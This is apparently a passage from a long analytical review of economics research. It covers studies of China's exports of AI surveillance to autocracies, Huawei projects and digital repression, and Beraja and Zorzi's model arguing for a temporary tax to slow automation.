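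Chinese aid does not explain China's lean, which barely changes when the authors control for it. US firms' own restrictions apparently don't explain it either. Three of the 23 US companies in the database have announced sales bans: Microsoft on sales to police departments, Google on sales to governments, and IBM on sales to certain types of regime. In deals made before the first ban, in 2018, US exports leaned toward strong democracies (−0.230), but that lean disappears when later deals are included. China's lean in the earlier deals is 0.166, with a standard error of 0.099, so it is no longer significant at the 5% level. A check that uses only deals from Feldstein's sources gives the same Chinese estimates to three decimal places, so the authors may have printed one set of results twice.

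Income is a more serious rival explanation. The regressions control for the size of an importer's economy but not for income per person, and autocracies tend to be poorer. The authors repeat the analysis with 167 other national characteristics in place of regime type. The coefficient is −0.242 for above-median income per person, slightly larger in size than the one for regime type, and 0.215 for above-median population. China's surveillance AI may therefore sell well in populous, poorer countries, many of which happen to be autocracies. The draft reports no regression that includes both regime type and income per person.

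All these figures depend on deals that someone chose to publicize. Feldstein warned that Huawei may have an incentive to advertise its surveillance systems while other companies hide theirs. US firms might well keep quiet about sales to repressive governments, although Beraja and colleagues found a US company's press release about a deal with Kuwait. They get similar results when they compare China with the rest of the world excluding the US. But unpublicized deals could still bias the comparison between China and the US, and firms in other democracies may keep their sales quiet too.

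*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance publication IPVM, found that some of Feldstein's sources described ordinary cameras with no AI. Feldstein removed several, and the research assistants who rejected three quarters of his sources probably caught most of the rest. The sales his sources missed are a bigger problem. According to IPVM, the camera maker Hikvision sells AI video surveillance in virtually every country and took an AI roadshow to 71 cities in Europe. Such off-the-shelf sales are rarely announced. If the database included them, China might have a link with almost every country, and a yes-or-no measure of trade would show little tilt toward autocracies.

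Feldstein replied that he was interested in large-scale government use, such as 1,000 facial-recognition cameras connected to an operations center, not in a few standalone cameras. The finding that China's exports lean toward autocracies would then apply to large, publicized projects and may not hold for its camera sales in general.

### Purchases in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues track autocracies and weak democracies year by year to see when they buy from China, using fixed effects for countries and years. They again measure unrest with GDELT's news data, but count twelve types of event instead of three. A country with one standard deviation more unrest is 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in the same year, with standard errors of 4.1 to 4.8 points. The estimate from the simplest version is not significant at the 5% level, and those from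 versions with more controls are right at the threshold.

Imports are not higher two years before the unrest or in the two years after it, which the authors take as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. But annual data cannot show which came first, because a contract signed in January and a protest in December of the same year count as simultaneous. A response within the year would also be quick for projects that often cost more than $20 million.

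The pattern does not appear for China's other frontier technologies or in strong democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies also import more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, but they do not receive more Chinese investment in infrastructure. This fits the idea that their governments are trying to buy means of control.

It is less clear that these countries turn to China in particular. In the commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman write that they import surveillance AI from China during unrest, "but not from the US". The estimates for US exports are larger than those for China, at 0.110 to 0.236, but their standard errors are about 0.14 or 0.15, so imports from the US could rise by more than imports from China, or not at all.

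### Does the trade entrench autocracy?

Beraja and colleagues then look at national elections, using an index built from a dataset that records, for example, whether the opposition could run, whether the press was biased and whether monitors were present. For 46 autocracies and weak democracies, they compare the change in this index between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s with the amount of surveillance AI each country bought from China in years of high unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in these imports is associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 in the index, depending on the controls. The fall is statistically significant, but when they count only smart-city deals, it is about 0.2 and not significant.

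Most of the fall comes from the parts of the index that cover peaceful elections and monitoring. The part on fair elections shows no clear change, although the commentary describes elections as becoming "less fair". A year-by-year version of the analysis does find a decline in fairness. The part on peaceful elections counts riots, protests and violence around the vote, so it partly measures unrest. The analysis controls for a country's total unrest, but that may not fully remove the overlap.

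Imports from the US are associated with a similar fall of 0.54 to 0.68, though the estimates are less precise. This makes it harder to attribute the decline to anything specific to Chinese technology. In both cases, the authors see the imports and the worse elections as joint results of a government's pursuit of control. They do not interpret the decline as an effect of the imports, despite the headline of their commentary.

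They also compare how often these countries became consolidated democracies. One of the 21 that bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest made the transition, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the chance of the heavy importers having one or none would have been about 11%. The authors call the sample small and say only that the whole set of tactics, including arms imports and worse elections, may entrench these regimes. Beraja went a little further, telling *Wired* in a remark quoted by MIT News that the exports "may kind of flip them to become more autocratic".

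The database also does not show how anyone used the systems. Feldstein found in 2019 that 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, and argued that whether a country abuses the technology depends most on the quality of its government.

### Huawei's projects and digital repression

Carter and Carter's 2025 study, *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, comes closer to measuring the consequences. It examines 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Most of the money went to telecommunications rather than facial recognition. For each country that received a project, the researchers use countries without one to estimate how experts would have rated four kinds of digital repression had there been no project, then compare these estimates with the actual ratings.

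After the projects, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring rose in autocracies by 20% to 25% of the usual gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. Carter and Carter find no clear or consistent effect in democracies. The contrast is weakest for social media monitoring, the outcome closest to surveillance, where the estimates are 0.19 to 0.24 for democracies and 0.28 to 0.42 for autocracies. None of the estimates for democracies is significant at the 5% level, and only three of the five for autocracies are.

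Experts might assume that repression is increasing wherever they see a Chinese presence. To test this, Carter and Carter look at Chinese aid and weapons and find no similar effect on the experts' ratings. General growth in internet access has no such effect either. Carter and Carter argue that secret contracts would make their estimates too low, because some countries in the comparison group would also have received Chinese technology.

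Carter and Carter's results on who receives the technology differ from those of Beraja and colleagues. Autocracies receive more Huawei projects in a simple comparison, but the difference disappears when Carter and Carter account for other characteristics. The projects go to populous countries, poorer countries and countries that already receive Chinese aid. They attribute the discrepancy to a difference between Huawei's projects and facial-recognition exports, which is possible. But they control for income per person and Beraja and colleagues' export study does not, so the discrepancy also adds to the doubt about whether China's exports are really tilted toward autocracies.

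They give examples of how much the buyer's institutions matter. In Uganda, police who had put spyware on the opposition leader Bobi Wine's phone asked Huawei engineers, who shared their office, to help them use it. Costa Rica was one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects. When its president quietly set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020 and he disbanded the unit. But in Zambia, which also had an elected government, Huawei engineers helped the security forces intercept journalists' encrypted messages and track their movements.

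### Evidence since 2021

More recent sources show that China's security exports have continued, but do not update the count of deals. USAGM's *China’s AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns* covers a 2025 report that says, in the present tense, that China exports disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, and more during unrest. These findings come from Beraja and colleagues, whose data stop in 2021. The report also describes sales to "swing states" between democracy and autocracy, and says Chinese companies train local security staff.

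Such training is part of China's wider police diplomacy. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who co-wrote the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), has since helped to compile data on this diplomacy. According to a June 2026 summary by the Strauss Center, China has signed at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006. In October 2026 the center reported that China had built police training facilities in at least four countries, including Costa Rica, a democracy, and Uzbekistan, an autocracy.

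China also exports censorship technology. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* describes a large data leak in September 2025 as the first verifiable technical evidence of how China develops its internet control system, and as evidence that China sells such tools abroad.

Western firms also supply surveillance AI. In 2019 Feldstein found surveillance AI from US companies in 32 countries and from Chinese companies in 63, and named France, Germany, Israel and Japan as other important suppliers. Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China’s surveillance system*, from November 2025, covers a report by Democrats on the US House committee on competition with China. If Chinese systems contain US technology, the exports that the database counts as Chinese may be partly American.

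### Regulating the trade

In their 2024 commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman call for tighter regulation of trade in AI because of its externalities, which are costs that a sale imposes on people who are not party to it. They compare software trained on data from political repression to goods made with child labor, and lost civil liberties in the importing country to pollution. They add that facial recognition can also benefit consumers and firms, so regulation needs careful design. The April 2025 draft also suggests following the model of rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and notes that countries must be able to commit credibly to enforcement.

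The comparison with pollution is weakest on enforcement. A government usually has some reason to keep pollution out, because pollution harms its own country. With surveillance AI, the importing government is often the customer and the exporting government supports the industry, so neither has much reason to stop the sale. Rules that applied only to Chinese firms would also leave governments free to buy from US firms, as some autocracies and weak democracies already do.

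Carter and Carter report that the US has sanctioned Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime and several other Chinese surveillance firms. Sanctions can restrict what these firms buy from or sell to Americans, but they do not forbid third countries from hiring them.

The Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for Sale* proposes that Australia and its partners compete for the customers instead, by offering public safety systems that respect civil liberties, along with funding, training and policy guidance. The proposal accounts for the many governments that want cameras for ordinary policing and choose Chinese ones partly for their price. It could work well in countries like Costa Rica, where prosecutors can enforce the rules against a president. In an autocracy, privacy safeguards would last only as long as the government wanted them.

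## Inefficient Automation: the case for slowing the replacement of workers

Beraja's argument about automation, "the Bad" of his lecture, rests on externalities, as does the case for regulating surveillance exports. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and the Dartmouth College economist Nathan Zorzi (2024) argue that firms replace workers too quickly because they ignore when the losses occur. The paper appeared in print in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Unlike the China studies, it starts from a mathematical model. Beraja and Zorzi first prove what follows from their assumptions, then choose numbers that match the US economy since 1980 and calculate how much automation should slow down.

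### Slow moves and limited credit

In the model, firms can automate routine occupations but not others. Automation lowers wages in routine occupations and raises them in the others, because it increases demand for what the others produce. Displaced workers therefore want to switch to those occupations.

Changing occupation takes time. Chances to move come at random, some movers spend a period unemployed or retraining, and all of them permanently lose some of their skill. A displaced worker's income therefore falls at first and later partly recovers, as studies of job loss also find.

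People who expect their income to recover would like to borrow until it does. In the model they cannot borrow enough, and they could not have insured themselves against the automation of their occupation, so they are short of cash in the early years.

The argument depends on both frictions. If workers could move instantly, their loss would be permanent, so they would have no higher future income to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they could spread the loss over their lives. In either case displaced workers would still be worse off, but firms would automate at an efficient pace.

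### Why firms automate too much

A firm in the model automates until a little more automation would only just pay for itself:

∫ Q_t·Δ_t dt = 0, where Q_t = exp(−ρt)·u′(cN_t)/u′(cN_0)

Here Δ_t is the output that slightly more automation adds at time t, minus its cost, and Q_t is today's value of a dollar at time t. The firm calculates Q_t from the market interest rate, which depends on workers in non-automated occupations (N) because they can save. Their impatience is ρ, their consumption is cN, and u′ is the value of an extra dollar, which is higher for people who consume less.

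Displaced workers (A) consume less now than they will later and cannot borrow to even this out, so a future dollar is worth less to them than Q_t. From their point of view, firms are too patient about the gains from automation, which come late because output rises as workers move to occupations where they produce more.

A two-period example, not taken from the paper, shows the difference. A project costs 100 now and yields 110 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, the 110 is worth 104.8 today, so the firm goes ahead. A displaced worker who cannot borrow might value next year's dollar at 85 cents, which makes the 110 worth only 93.5. If displaced and other workers share the costs and returns equally, and the government values a dollar today the same for both, the average value of next year's dollar is about 90 cents. The 110 is then worth 99.1, which is less than the project costs, so the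 project should not go ahead.

Displaced workers also lose wages, and their loss has a constant part and a part that only shifts income from this year to next. Suppose the second part takes 20 from a displaced worker now and returns 21 next year, while other workers receive the 20 and give up the 21. At a 5% interest rate, 21 next year is worth 20 now, so the other workers gain nothing. The displaced worker is in effect forced to lend at 5% when she would have wanted nearly 18%, so the 21 is worth only 17.85 to her now and she loses 2.15.

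The general result has the same logic. Starting from the firm's choice, the effect of more automation on welfare is

∫ (ωA_t − ωN_t)·(∂cA_t/∂α) dt < 0

where α is the amount of automation and ωA_t and ωN_t are the weights that each group puts on consumption at time t. Displaced workers put more weight on the early years, when automation hurts them most. Each set of weights adds up to one over time, so any constant loss drops out of the formula. A government that used it would therefore not be taxing automation out of a taste for redistribution, because the formula counts only the cost of bad timing.

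Beraja and Zorzi also prove that the government could make displaced workers better off without making anyone in the other occupations worse off. It would have to tax automation and let fewer displaced workers move into those occupations, which would keep wages there higher. This policy is awkward because most retraining programs try to do the opposite. Displaced workers still gain overall in the model because slower automation helps them early on, while the better jobs they give up would have benefited them later.

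In the basic model, a tax on automation is justified only temporarily, to slow automation's arrival. Once displaced workers have finished moving to new occupations, their incomes are steady and they no longer need to borrow. New generations choose whichever occupation pays more, which brings wages back into line.

### Earlier arguments for a tax

Economists had already proposed taxes on robots and capital for other reasons. Beraja and Zorzi cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, and Costinot and Werning, who justify taxing automation to reduce inequality. In their models the market automates efficiently, so the government gives up some output to make incomes more equal. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, by contrast, the tax both improves efficiency and narrows the gap between workers.

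Older work, including Aiyagari's, finds that a permanent tax on capital can improve efficiency when people cannot insure themselves against personal bad luck. That argument concerns how much capital an economy should have in the long run and does not consider workers who lose their occupations. Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation would hold even without the personal bad luck that the older argument depends on.

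### How much slower?

Beraja and Zorzi quantify the argument using a richer model with unemployment benefits, progressive taxes and unpredictable earnings. Routine occupations account for 56% of US jobs in 1980, and about 10% of workers change occupation each year. Movers lose 18% of their productivity and spend an average of nearly four months unemployed, with benefits that replace 40% of their earnings. Nobody in the model can borrow. The model also matches the pay gap between routine and other occupations, which ends at about 36%, and half of the change occurs in the first 15 years.

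Without a tax, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its long-run level. The best policy found in "Inefficient Automation" extends this to 22 years. Its tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, reaches 6.5% to 7% a decade later, and falls to about zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain as much as they would from consuming 0.80% more throughout their lives. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, so the tax alone does not benefit everyone. The overall gain is 0.20%.

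In this model, the tax returns to zero partly by assumption. Beraja and Zorzi compare only policies that all end in the long run and differ in how long they hold back the pay gap. They expect a more flexible policy to do better, because the model also includes the uninsured risks that can justify a permanent tax.

The published gain is about a nineteenth of the original estimate. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in the working-paper version of *Inefficient Automation*, reported a gain of about 4%:

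| | Working paper, 2022 | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1970 | 1980 |
| Real interest rate | 4% | 2% |
| Liquid assets relative to GDP | 75% | 50% |
| Years to get halfway, no tax | 20 | 16 |
| Years to get halfway, best policy | 47 | 22 |
| Overall welfare gain | 3.8% | 0.20% |

In a news release about the working paper, Olson (2022) wrote that the speed of automation "should be cut in half", but in the published version the cut is only about a quarter.

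Neither version explains the drop in the estimated gain, but wages are probably part of the reason. In the working paper, wages in automated occupations are about 35% lower after 15 years. In the published version, the gap between the two kinds of occupation is only about 20% by then, and Beraja and Zorzi note that the gains are larger when the gap opens faster. The gain can also depend heavily on workers' liquid assets. In the working paper, nearly doubling these assets cuts the gain from 3.8% to 0.6%. The published estimate varies less, from 0.19% to 0.29% across their checks, although none of these includes a similarly large increase in liquid assets. The model therefore supports some delay more strongly than it supports any particular amount of delay.

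### Helping workers directly

In theory, paying displaced workers is better than taxing automation. Beraja and Zorzi agree that large enough payments would remove the borrowing problem and with it the need for a tax. But they doubt that governments can manage this, because officials would need to know who had lost income to automation and when, whereas a tax on automation can depend on the date alone. The taxes funding the payments could also leave other workers short of cash.

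The working paper tests a one-time payment of $10,000 to every worker in an automated occupation, the maximum allowed under one US program for workers displaced by trade. The payment alone raises welfare by 0.3%, compared with 3.8% for the tax. Together they raise it by 3.9%, so the tax is still worthwhile when support is generous. For a government that also values equality, the gains are 3.0% from the payment, 5.9% from the tax and 8.7% from the combination, which gives it good reason to use both.

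A single payment at the start is a weak alternative to the tax, since displaced workers are short of cash for years. The published version of "Inefficient Automation" instead considers wage supplements paid throughout the transition. These would have to be worth $19,116 per worker, or about 30% of average annual earnings, to help displaced workers as much as the tax does. They would cost roughly $1.1 trillion in total, about 40 times the long-run value of the 2022 budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main US program for workers who lose jobs to trade. That total is a strong reason to doubt that Congress would fund the supplements, but a weaker reason to think the tax is better for society, because supplements move money between people and waste only what is lost in raising and distributing it.

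Beraja and Zorzi conclude that slowing automation would be worthwhile even if the government made retraining quicker. In their working paper, the gain from slowing automation falls only from 3.8% to 3.5% when the average spell of unemployment or retraining is lengthened from about three months to two years.

### Defining automation, and competing with countries that do not slow down

Some governments have singled out particular kinds of automation. Beraja and Zorzi point to South Korea, which cut its tax credits for automation, to Nevada's tax on transport companies that use autonomous vehicles, and to a proposal in Geneva to tax shops that install automated cashiers. They concede that it may be harder to identify which AI software displaces workers, since one program might replace some employees and make others more productive.

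A broad tax on AI would be a poor substitute for a tax on automation, because it would also discourage some investments that raise productivity without displacing anyone. In an extension of the model in the working paper, the best policy subsidizes such investments.

Beraja and Zorzi do not insist on a net tax. Governments often subsidize investment for other good reasons, and research that Beraja and Zorzi cite suggests that the US tax code favors automation. Their results would then imply that governments should temporarily cut those subsidies. Alternatively, governments could require firms that automate to pay severance, which would put the cost on layoffs, so governments would not have to classify machines.

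The paper does not directly answer the worry that other countries will not slow down, because it models a single economy without foreign trade. If a tax drove production abroad, workers would still lose their jobs, and the country would also lose the output. Beraja and Zorzi say their mechanism could apply to offshoring too, so these workers would face the same shortage of cash. A temporary tax of 5% to 7% might not move many factories, but software is easier to buy from abroad.

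### Does the argument fit current AI?

The model describes the automation of routine work since 1980. Beraja and Zorzi expect their argument to apply best to industrial robots, automated cashiers and autonomous vehicles, which tend to displace workers with few savings. AI that processes language tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily.

Beraja now lists worker adjustment among his research topics, and he returned to this distinction in his 2025 chapter with Yuchtman. They conclude that the economic case for intervention is weaker for generative AI than for autonomous vehicles, though political pressure may be greater because highly paid workers have more influence. For autonomous vehicles, they cite estimates ranging from 294,000 long-distance truck drivers who could be replaced to 15 million workers affected to some degree. They also discuss how AI that monitors employees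 can cause stress and distrust among people who keep their jobs, although it might help employers find out why staff are unhappy.

Newer research suggests that pay is too rough a guide to who needs help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) finds that some workers who are highly exposed to AI are relatively well equipped to adjust. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs. These workers will not necessarily lose their jobs, but if they do, Beraja and Zorzi's argument may well apply to them.

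Recent evidence also suggests that moving between jobs has become harder. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that since large language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more among US workers with high AI exposure and adoption. When Beraja and Zorzi assume less movement between occupations, displaced workers' gain from the tax rises from 0.80% to 0.93%, but the overall gain stays at 0.20%, so harder moves strengthen the case for a tax only to a limited extent. Ahn and Carollo also find that exposed workers increasingly change what they do within their jobs, a way of adjusting that Beraja and Zorzi's model leaves out.

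If AI lowers wages faster than earlier automation did, the model implies a larger gain from slowing it down. AI might also hurt people at the start of their careers, whereas new workers in the model can freely enter any occupation and lose slightly from the tax. If AI removed the junior jobs in which people learn, some new workers would need the protection that only existing workers get in the model.

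The argument also depends on displaced workers being able to move to other occupations. In the model, nearly half of occupations are permanently safe from automation. If AI automated most of those too, fewer displaced workers could expect their incomes to recover, so they would have less reason to borrow. In the extreme case where no one can change occupations, the efficiency argument for delay disappears and only the older argument about inequality remains.
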